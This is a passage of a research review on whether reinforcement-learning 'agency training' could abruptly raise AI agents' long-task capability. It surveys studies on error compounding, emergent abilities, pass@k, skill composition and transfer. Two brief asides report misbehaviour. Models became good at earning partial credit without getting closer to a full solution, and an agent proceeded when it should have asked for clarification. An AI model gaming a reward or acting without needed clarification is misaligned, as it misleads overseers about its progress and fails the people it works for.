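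Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't distinguish between these explanations and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant during a task, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as on one run of a two-hour task, however much tasks differ in difficulty. If the rate falls during a task, the second hour is less risky than the first, so the agent should succeed more often on the two-hour run than on both one-hour runs.

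Zhao found no model for which METR's data clearly showed a falling failure rate. For all five of the strongest models in METR's older data release, the results suggested a rising one. Results from the newer release were less consistent. Among its ten strongest models, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. If longer tasks are harder per minute of human work, the failure rate would appear to rise even for an agent whose performance never deteriorated. Determining whether it does rise requires experiments that lengthen the same task.

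### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so a model could fail only by carrying out the plan incorrectly.

Nearly all of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, the best of the first group tested, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate, that would mean about 95.5% accuracy per turn. This is lower than first-turn accuracy partly because the first turn only adds a number to zero, but accuracy also kept falling as the task continued.

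To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they filled it with correct answers, the largest models they tested were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. They also found the effect in more realistic tests of agents, including one that simulates online shopping.

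If any error is fatal, this effect doesn't change whether a task succeeds, because the effect starts only after an error, when the task has already failed. It matters for agents that could otherwise recover. An agent that has just broken the tax module needs to work carefully to fix it, but a record of recent failures makes a model of this kind less accurate.

Fine-tuning seems to help here. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the record of earlier turns was entirely wrong or correct. The training may have shifted them from producing likely continuations toward producing right answers. But the setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the record, and removing history helped ordinary models too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully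 solve the problem.

The researchers also gave models many words in one turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage four words, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. This looks like the kind of gain the overhang argument predicts, but much of it comes from writing out the working, since ordinary models also improved greatly when allowed to do so. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Under the basic model, those figures correspond to one error in about 9,800 steps and one in about 1,900, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step accounts for the fivefold difference in length.

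### Where long tasks go wrong

Adding up numbers involves little of what makes real work difficult. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The study made tasks longer by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together.

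If every step carried the same risk, success would fall fastest at the start and then level off. But it usually held steady or declined slowly over the first few extensions and then collapsed. The collapse came very early for websites and the robot, and later for operating systems and databases. Each extension could add several actions, so the exact shape of these curves means little. Still, small, independent errors alone can't easily produce a plateau followed by a collapse.

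Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. About 72.5% were errors in carrying out the task, including bad plans, misread instructions and early mistakes that caused later ones. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. In one case, a shopping agent set a filter for new items, browsed for a long time and then added a refurbished one to the basket. The categories are somewhat blurred. Two human experts who sorted the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

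A simple habit of checking might miss the shopping agent's error. An agent can catch a broken edit by running the tests, but it gets no such signal in the shop when it forgets an instruction. To repair such errors, it would have to keep comparing its work with the original request. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems and recommend better designs for planning and memory. Their evidence for this is limited because they tested only one generation of models and none of the designs they recommend.

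### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about a similar question since 2022, mostly for short tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition, and accuracy rose sharply at that size. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but a Google model with 540 billion parameters scored above chance.

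Some fine-tuning methods had thresholds too. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design, so the threshold depended on the method as well as size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sudden rise often comes from the scoring. An addition test usually counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets 3% of the answers right. At 70% per digit it gets 17%, and at 90% it gets 59%. This is p^n again, with n equal to five. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that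 gave partial credit and found that larger models got the digits right increasingly often, with no sudden rise.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but noted that abrupt rises also occur on multiple-choice questions, where the answer has only one part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later supported this point. It scored models by the probability they gave to the correct choice on two large exams, one in English and one in Chinese. The scores still stayed flat until the models predicted text well enough, and then rose.

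Random variation between training runs can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained with different random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights. Even on a continuous score, the results fell into two clusters. As models grow, more of them can land in the upper cluster, so the average over many runs rises smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A developer can rarely afford to repeat its largest run, so it might see a jump where the average of many runs at each size would show a gradual trend.

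The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is still a good guide for forecasting long tasks. An agent's error rate per step can fall measurably for years while its success rate on a 200-step task stays near zero, so a developer who tracks only the success rate will be surprised by a jump they could have forecast. The jump still matters to the accountant even if a forecaster predicted it, because the accountant needs correct invoices. A repair that gets 199 steps right and one wrong may be useless, or even harmful if it corrupts the tax records.

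### Using fine-tuning to predict a threshold

Per-step error rates are useful only when a task divides neatly into steps. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer a method that doesn't require such steps. They found that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples in its prompt can often do it after fine-tuning on that task. As models get stronger, accuracy still stays flat and then rises, but with fine-tuning the rise begins in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moves it to weaker ones still.

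To make a prediction, the researchers fine-tuned many partly trained copies of a small model on different amounts of data. They measured each copy's strength by its pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For each amount of data D, they estimated the loss E at which accuracy began to rise, using the formula

E = a × (log D)^b + C

They fitted a, b and C to the results, then reduced D to the few examples that fit in a prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which they predict a model will start to manage the task without fine-tuning.

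Snell and colleagues made predictions from models with 3 billion parameters, nearly all of which performed at or near chance, and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks. For a broad multiple-choice exam and school mathematics problems, they could make predictions from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold, and for tests of common sense and grammar, with about half. OpenAI has predicted results for models trained with 1,000 times as much computation, but only for abilities that models already had to some degree.

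In a harder case, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models on difficult programming problems. Without fine-tuning, even the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They used the method to predict that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model in the series to test this prediction.

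These results make it more plausible that the same agency training could fail on one model and work on the next. A developer could look for such a threshold in advance by fine-tuning its current models on increasing amounts of long-task data and checking where success begins to rise. But Snell and colleagues trained their models for one narrow task at a time, and they warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills.

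## Does agency training create planning ability or bring out what is already there?

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned their models on worked examples, whereas agency training relies mostly on scores, which rate an attempt without showing what the model should have done. What this training can achieve depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If the model already plans well occasionally, training only has to make it do so regularly. That could happen quickly, but the model would plan no better than it already does at its best. If training has to build planning from nothing, it has no such limit but probably needs far more attempts.

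### How a score changes a model

Suppose an agent attempts the invoice repair eight times, each time on a fresh copy of the program, and two attempts pass the tests. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares every attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

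The standard deviation here is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the agent more likely to write what it wrote in the two successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the six failures. The agent moves on to other tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Every action in an attempt gets the same credit or blame, as in AlphaGo's self-play. If the agent spent thirty actions on the wrong file before it found the fault, training reinforces those actions too. Longer attempts contain more irrelevant actions, so it takes more attempts to sort the useful ones from the rest.

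When all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model doesn't change. Eight successes teach it equally little.

| Success rate | Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 8% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.01 bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The last column comes from the standard formula for a result that succeeds with probability p:

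H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt that was almost certain to fail tells the model almost nothing when it does.

### The price of one bit

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares how much information models get from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. He estimates that each token gives a model about 3 bits of information during most of pretraining. A reasoning problem may take 10,000 tokens and yield at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an agent writes about a million tokens per attempt at a task that takes a skilled person an hour or two. Agency training on such tasks would then offer roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

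Ajeya Cotra had made a related argument in 2020, in a forecast of how much computation very capable AI would need. She defined the horizon length as how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change to a model has made it better or worse. If the number of training examples stays the same, the computation needed for training grows in proportion to this length. Each example of a task that takes an eight-hour working day needs 480 times as much computation as an example of a task that takes a minute.

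Both arguments make it hard to believe that a small amount of agency training could teach planning from nothing. They are much weaker against the idea that training brings out an existing ability, because choosing between existing habits takes very little information. In principle, ten bits are enough to pick out one of about a thousand ways of working. Ord warns that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial scores can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are far more useful than others. For example, whether an agent finished its task is usually more useful to learn than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

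In his preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to calculate that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He attributes the first reasoning models' rapid gains to developers starting with very little reinforcement learning, which made such large increases feasible. On this account, agency training produces rapid gains at first, then slower ones as its budget approaches that of pretraining.

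Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this estimate is based on little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since those models. It adds that training can enable a model to do tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of thinking time. If so, an exchange rate between training and inference compute understates what training does.

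### A model whose whole education is known

Nobody outside the large AI companies knows exactly what their models were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether a skill that appears after further training is new. Men, Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) by training a small language model of about 100 million parameters from scratch on text they had generated.

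The text described three artificial worlds: fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. Each had 4,000 named items and rules for combining them. In one task the model had to make a "starquench vial" from nine ingredients, some of them useless. It had to recall from training that the vial required two intermediate products, work backwards to the ingredients it had, and begin by combining a mithril lump with a sylph filament. Short tasks took 1 to 5 combining steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more, with a limit of 20. The researchers tested each version of the model on 1,440 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

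Learning to write out a plan improved the model's success rate, especially on longer tasks. A version trained to state the goal, recall the rule and check the inventory before choosing an action succeeded on 98.9% of attempts at short tasks, compared with 89.5% for a version trained to output only its next action. The gap grew to 39 percentage points on medium-length tasks and 46 on long ones.

Men and colleagues then varied how many long examples the pretraining data included. A model trained only on short tasks succeeded on 90% of attempts at short tasks, 0.4% at medium-length tasks and none at long ones. It could perform the individual steps but could not combine them into longer sequences. Adding 5% of the available medium-length examples raised the success rate on medium-length tasks to 45%. Long tasks required a larger share of examples. With all the short and medium-length examples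 but no long ones, the model solved 2.7% of long tasks at least once in eight attempts. With 5% of the long examples it solved 11.5%, and with half of them 78.5%.

This is good evidence for the second premise of the overhang argument, that a few missing skills can hold back a knowledgeable model. It also suggests how an overhang could disappear before agency training begins. Ordinary pretraining text contains long stretches of purposeful work, such as worked proofs and records of programmers fixing bugs, so a pretrained model may already have received its 5%.

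Bad examples affected the result even more. The researchers mixed well-planned solutions with ones in which the model grabbed items from its inventory without a plan. With only good solutions, average success across the three task lengths was 79%. With four styles of good solution and four of bad, it fell to 26%, with less than 1% on long tasks. With four good styles and eight bad ones, it was 15%, and the model completed no long tasks. One wasted action does little harm in a three-step task, but several use up the step limit in a long one.

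### Where later training helped

Those three models gave Men and colleagues a range of starting points for fine-tuning. They tried GRPO, with a reward only for finishing the task, and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model acts as teacher. The student attempts a task itself, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards those the teacher would have given at that point:

loss = Σ D(p, q)

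Here p is the student's set of probabilities for the next token, q is the teacher's, and D measures how far apart they are. The sum runs over every token the student wrote, so even a failed attempt gives the student thousands of corrections. The teacher in these experiments solved every task.

The table gives average success across short, middle and long test tasks, after fine-tuning on alchemy tasks of a single length.

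| Pretraining examples | Before | GRPO: short tasks | GRPO: middle tasks | GRPO: long tasks | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 77.6–78.2% |
| Four good styles, four bad | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% | 41.3–42.7% |
| Four good styles, eight bad | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 33.6–34.1% |

In the top row, fine-tuning was unnecessary. The model already planned well whenever it could, and its remaining failures came from recipes it hadn't learned, which fine-tuning did little to fix. In the middle row, fine-tuning worked because the model had both good and bad habits, and the reward could reinforce the good ones. In the bottom row, GRPO helped only when the researchers trained on short tasks. On longer tasks, nearly every attempt failed, so good habits earned no more reward than bad ones. Men and colleagues call this region unsupported.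 Distillation still worked there, raising the success rate on long tasks from zero to about 5%.

Distillation needs a teacher that can already plan, so some other process has to produce the first good planner. Distillation also made the student's attempts more alike. In the middle row, students trained by distillation solved 46% to 48% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, while those trained by GRPO solved 53% to 55%.

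A perfect teacher could also do harm if it had learned recipes that were equally valid but different from the student's. Training with such a teacher cut the student's success at middle-length alchemy from 13% to 6%, while a teacher whose recipes matched raised it to 42%. In the mismatched training, performance improved at first as the student picked up better planning habits, then collapsed as the teacher's recipes disrupted the ones the student already knew.

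Good habits, by contrast, transferred from one world to another. In a separate experiment, a teacher that could only do alchemy raised the student's success on middle-length alchemy tasks from 42% to 62%. The student also improved from 35% to 53% in farming and from 30% to 49% in electronics. But training in alchemy did not lead the student to use a planning style in a world whose pretraining examples lacked it.

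The researchers also trained students with the alchemy, farming and electronics teachers in turn, to test what happens when a habit that works in one world fails in another. If one planning style worked in all three worlds, the student learned it and finished with about 90% success on short tasks in each. If no such style existed, training with the electronics teacher undid earlier learning, and success on short alchemy tasks fell from 90% to 16%.

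In these small worlds, fine-tuning brought out planning that the model had learned in pretraining and added little of what was missing. The worlds had exact rules, the plans followed a few fixed templates, and no task took more than 20 steps. The experiment can't show where today's commercial models would fall in the table, and a much larger model has many more habits that fine-tuning could bring out.

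### Do rare successes count as an existing ability?

Researchers who study ordinary language models need some other way to find out what a model could do before training. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance per attempt is p, it solves a problem within k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A solution that turns up once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of appearing within 256.

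Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this test to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, the success rate for single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

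Starting models had also solved nearly all the problems that their trained versions could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more likely and some rarer ones less likely. With distillation, by contrast, a model that learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its starting model, however many attempts they were given.

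A lucky guess can inflate pass@k. Answers in AIME, one of the mathematics competitions in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the model rarely solved. On an easier test of school mathematics, there were 25 such problems for the starting model, and it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. On AIME, they found sound solutions to five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to get right by luck, and the programming results followed the same pattern.

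The test has a more serious weakness for long tasks. Suppose a model takes the right action 90% of the time and a task needs 200 right actions in a row. Its chance of success is about one in 1.4 billion, so no practical number of attempts would show that it can do every step. If training raised the rate per action to 99.5%, the model would succeed 37% of the time. Under pass@k this would look like a new ability, although the model had only become more reliable at what it already did. Men and colleagues saw a similar pattern. One of their models solved 0.2% of middle-length tasks within eight attempts before distillation and 31% afterwards, but they attribute the gain to habits already present in pretraining.

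Yue and colleagues tested only problems that a model answers in a single response. They suggest that training on many rounds of interaction might create new abilities, and their results can't rule that out for agents.

Even if agency training only brings out abilities a model already has, it could still produce a large jump in goal-directed capability. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little practical use, so making that success dependable is a real gain, whatever its source. There was a lot of room for such gains in one comparison of six training methods. Even after training, the models' success rate on a single attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the starting model's success rate when it was allowed 256 attempts. It is unclear how much of that gap training can close, because a model that gets one attempt has to pick the right one from many possible solutions.

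### Building new skills from old ones

A stronger case for new abilities comes from problems that the starting model always fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The solutions are written in a programming language invented for the study, so no model could have seen one before. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After a suitable course of reinforcement learning, it solved all of them.

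In the ordinary sense, the model had learned to do something it could not do before. But a model with a true success rate of one in 20,000 would also, more often than not, fail all 12,800 attempts. The result contradicts the claim that training can't take a model beyond what pass@k detects, though it does not prove that the winning strategy was wholly absent before training. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, an experiment in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in a set of visual puzzles it had initially done badly on.

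Training might also create a skill by combining old ones. Lifan Yuan and others reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to do this. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped a model that had already seen skills combined to build longer combinations, but did not teach a model to combine them from scratch. The problems were chains of calculations in which each answer fed into the next, and the reinforcement learning used chains of three to five parts. A model that had already seen worked examples with two parts improved substantially, while one that could do every part but had never seen two joined together did not improve at all.

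Other experiments suggest the same. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but failed in almost all cases when a problem needed two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on joined problems, where the answer to one supplies a number for the next. Training on pairs raised success on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training skills separately may not prepare a model to combine them, but that practice at combining them also improves the separate skills.

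When models do learn to combine skills, they seem to master some combinations earlier than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, (2 + 5) × (7 − 3) makes 28. Models learned solutions like this one, which splits into two equal halves, before deeply nested ones such as 2 + (5 × (7 − 3)). They stayed weak at solutions with most of the operations on the right-hand side. They also solved games with more numbers than they had trained on, so they were reusing parts of solutions and not just recalling whole ones.

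Together with the results from the small crafting worlds, these results make it hard to argue that agency training only creates planning ability or only brings out what is already there. Reinforcement learning can extend a skill well beyond what a model's unaided attempts would show, but it seems to need a first example to work from, whether from pretraining, worked solutions or a rare lucky attempt.

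### Smooth curves

Developers would find a jump easier to foresee if performance followed a known curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues propose one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. For example, if a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 4,000 hours on one graphics processor and B equal to 1, it reaches 28% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 4,000, 52% after 16,000 and just under 58% after 64,000.

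This looks like a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but each hour in the example adds less than the one before.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the curve is based on experiments that used more than 400,000 processor hours, and developers can fit it to an early, low-compute part of a run and extrapolate. The size of the pretrained model mattered most. A large model used a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation to match and then pass a model with 8 billion parameters. This agrees with the second and third premises of the overhang argument, since the more capable model performed better after less training.

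Khatri and colleagues' smooth curves track the average success rate on 1,000 problems of the same kind as the training problems, and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 processor hours. An average over many problems can rise smoothly even if the model masters each one abruptly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears beyond the budget of most training runs, and that a straight line against the logarithm of computation fits the earlier part about as well as a curve with a plateau. Both fits predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the computation used for fitting. Their predictions for programming and planning were more variable, so this method may be less reliable for forecasting agents.

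### A long wait and a sudden rise

The Manufactoria model learned very differently. When it was rewarded only for programs that passed every test, it learned nothing, because no attempt ever succeeded. Sun and colleagues then gave it partial credit for each test passed. It improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Next, they switched a model first trained with partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, or some 350,000 attempts, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues report the same pattern with other models and other kinds of problem.

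A simple calculation shows why a steady process can produce such a curve. Suppose that one strategy always works, the others always fail, and the model picks the winning one with probability p. Under the most basic form of reinforcement learning, p then changes at a rate proportional to

p² × (1 − p)²

When the model's success rate is low, making it ten times higher makes it rise a hundred times faster. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes almost ten times as long as going from 1% to 10%. In going from 0.1% to 50%, the model spends 89% of the time below 1% and about 1% above 10%. GRPO softens this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but doesn't remove it.

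A developer who ran enough attempts to tell a 0.1% success rate from a 0.3% one would have warning of the sudden jump, but running that many would be expensive for tasks that take an agent hours.

Three features of the experiment made a sudden jump more likely. All the problems belonged to one family, a single key strategy solved them, and near misses earned no reward. The smooth curves came from broad collections of problems, some of which the model could solve from the start.

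### Changing the shape with better feedback

When a task has many separate tests, the simplest alternative to waiting for a lucky success is to give partial credit. A repair that passes nine tests out of ten then earns more reward than one that passes two, so the model can learn before it fully succeeds. The Manufactoria runs also show that a model can become good at earning partial credit without getting any closer to a complete solution, so it may need a stricter reward later.

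Starting with easier tasks also works, at least in the crafting worlds. GRPO on middle or long tasks did not improve the model with the worst pretraining examples, but GRPO on short tasks raised its average success by 7 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain was on short and middle tasks, so the developer would have to lengthen the tasks as the model improved. Doing so would keep the success rate near the level where the model learns most from each attempt, and would tend to replace one late jump with a series of smaller gains.

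A developer can also make the environment more informative. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) trained small agents on simulated science experiments and on conversations that require software tools. In the first half of training, the environment sometimes suggested a useful next action, such as going to the laboratory. In the second half, it instead sometimes gave fuller descriptions of what had happened. The researchers then tested the agents without this help.

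Ordinary reinforcement learning (200 steps of GRPO) raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the science tasks from 4% to 29%. With richer feedback, it reached 34%. Across both sets of tasks, two model sizes and three training methods, the extra feedback added an average of 2.8 percentage points. These scores all come from the best point in each run, so they are slightly inflated. The extra feedback also lowered one agent's score from 41% to 34% on requests that left out essential information, perhaps because the agent had learned to proceed when it should have asked for clarification.

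These remedies don't always make progress more gradual. In the Manufactoria experiment, partial credit led the model to abruptly learn a task that it would never have learned otherwise. A new way of getting past the first failures could let models abruptly learn a whole class of long tasks that developers had tried and given up on.

### One cliff or many

An abrupt rise on one family of puzzles does not amount to a jump in an agent's time horizon, which averages over many kinds of work. Hanson argued that such averages tend to rise smoothly. But if a model fails at forty of a hundred kinds of task because it lacks one habit, such as checking each result against the original request, acquiring that habit can raise its average success rate by as much as forty percentage points.

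The crafting worlds give some support to the idea that different tasks depend on the same missing habit, because a better way of planning learned in alchemy helped in farming and electronics at once. The recipes did not carry over, and work that depends on specific knowledge should improve piece by piece. The number game also suggests gradual gains, since its models learned some combinations well before others. Training costs make gradual gains more likely too. The longest tasks are the most expensive to train on and give the least information when a model fails, so developers have good reason to start with shorter ones and work up.

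A jump is therefore most likely when a pretrained model already has good planning habits mixed in with many bad ones, has had few earlier rounds of training to bring the good ones out, and has so far received rewards too sparse to reinforce them. These conditions fit a developer's first serious attempts at agency training better than later ones.

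## Does planning skill learned on some tasks carry over to others?

Developers can train an agent on only a small part of the work that people might give it. The effect on its overall goal-directed capability therefore depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks of a kind that the training did not contain. Suppose the training tasks make up a share w of all the work, training raises the success rate on them by g percentage points, and a fraction f of that gain carries over to everything else. The average success rate then rises by

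g × (w + (1 − w) × f)

Suppose software repair is a fifth of the work and training raises success there by 30 points. The average success rate rises by 6 points if none of that gain carries over to other work, and by 18 points if half of it does. If practice at repairs instead lowers success on other work by 3 points, the average rises by only 3.6 points. High transfer would let one training run produce a jump in many fields together. With almost no transfer, each field needs its own tasks and tests, and progress comes one field at a time as developers build them.

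### What can carry over

The agent that learned to repair invoice software might next be asked to check a quarter's travel claims against a company's rules. It may bring useful knowledge, such as how to round sales tax. It may bring general habits, such as checking a total after every change, going back when a figure doesn't match, and keeping track of which claims it has read. Or it may only be familiar with the tools and format, such as how to open a file through the scaffold and mark its final answer for the scoring program.

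Knowledge learned on one task helps with another only where both rely on the same facts. Familiarity with a format can raise test scores a lot, but a model gets this improvement only once, and commercial models have usually practiced common formats already. General habits matter most for a sudden jump in capability, because a habit such as repairing errors lets a model complete longer tasks in almost any field. In the small crafting worlds, planning habits carried over but recipes did not. Experiments with ordinary language models rarely separate these causes as clearly.

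### From mathematics to planning

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models fine-tuned to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much in other areas. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or family did, so the researchers compared two methods directly. They fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters, using only mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right answer.

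| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Conversation, instructions and similar (average of four tests) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Better mathematical reasoning probably explains little of the rise in planning, even though the rise looks like a large transfer effect. A third copy of the model was trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning. Its mathematics average rose by less than five points, to 32.3%, yet it had the best planning score of all, 69.3%. The starting model had scored only 10% on a test of answering questions in conversation. It may have failed many planning questions because it did not answer in the expected form, which any of the three kinds of training could have corrected.

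Format is a weaker explanation for the programming results. Both imitation copies had learned to answer questions, and both got worse at programming, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved by 11 points. General habits of reasoning could account for that gain. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had mostly raised the probabilities of logical words such as "But" and "So", which often introduce a second thought. Imitation had also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it is less likely to change how the model writes about everything else.

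### From small games to other tasks

Answering questions about plans is still far from carrying one out. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes closer by training on games that require a sequence of moves. It used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Sokoban, with one box on a 6-by-6 board, and separately on Tetris, with two simple pieces on a 4-by-4 board. The model had to write down its thoughts before acting.

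Sokoban training raised success on Sokoban itself only from 11% to 24%. It also raised success on an even simpler Tetris game from 9% to 18%. Success on school mathematics stayed at about 89%, and success at writing database queries fell from 25% to 17.5%. Tetris training also lowered success at writing database queries, to about 20%.

The most informative test was Blocksworld with three blocks, because the researchers described the same puzzles in several ways. After Sokoban training, success rose from 9% to 30% on puzzles shown as a small diagram and from 18% to 33% on puzzles given as a list of numbers, but stayed at about 64% on puzzles described in ordinary sentences. Better planning should have raised success on the sentence version too, so the model had probably become better at reading positions from symbols. However, when the models acted without writing out their reasoning, success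 on the sentence version rose from 34% to 45%, which is some evidence that planning did improve.

Sokoban training also seemed to help with WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy an item that matches a request. When the model had to write down its thoughts before acting, success rose from 7% to 19%. But without that requirement, the model succeeded 38% of the time even before Sokoban training, so it could already shop and the required format was lowering its score. Without the requirement, Sokoban training raised success by only 4 to 6 points. Sokoban doesn't teach anything about shopping, so this smaller gain might come from practice at choosing actions turn by turn.

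Self-play on games has produced larger gains in reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models for 400 steps on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a bargaining game, which they played against themselves, and then gave them eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Average scores rose from 34.0% to 44.5% for a pretrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and from 39.5% to 49.6% for one with 8 billion. Training on poker alone raised the smaller model's average to 43.4%.

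Models that had already been fine-tuned in other ways gained far less. An instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went from 60.4% to 61.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning probably teaches much of what the pretrained models learned from the games. The win rates in the games also suggest this. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pretrained model won 19% of the time on average, the model trained on three of those games won 59.5%, and an ordinary instruction-following model won 57.6%. In one dice game, the pretrained model won 0.2% of the time, while every fine-tuned model won more than 97%, whichever game it had trained on. Differences that large are more likely to come from knowing how to enter a move than from strategy.

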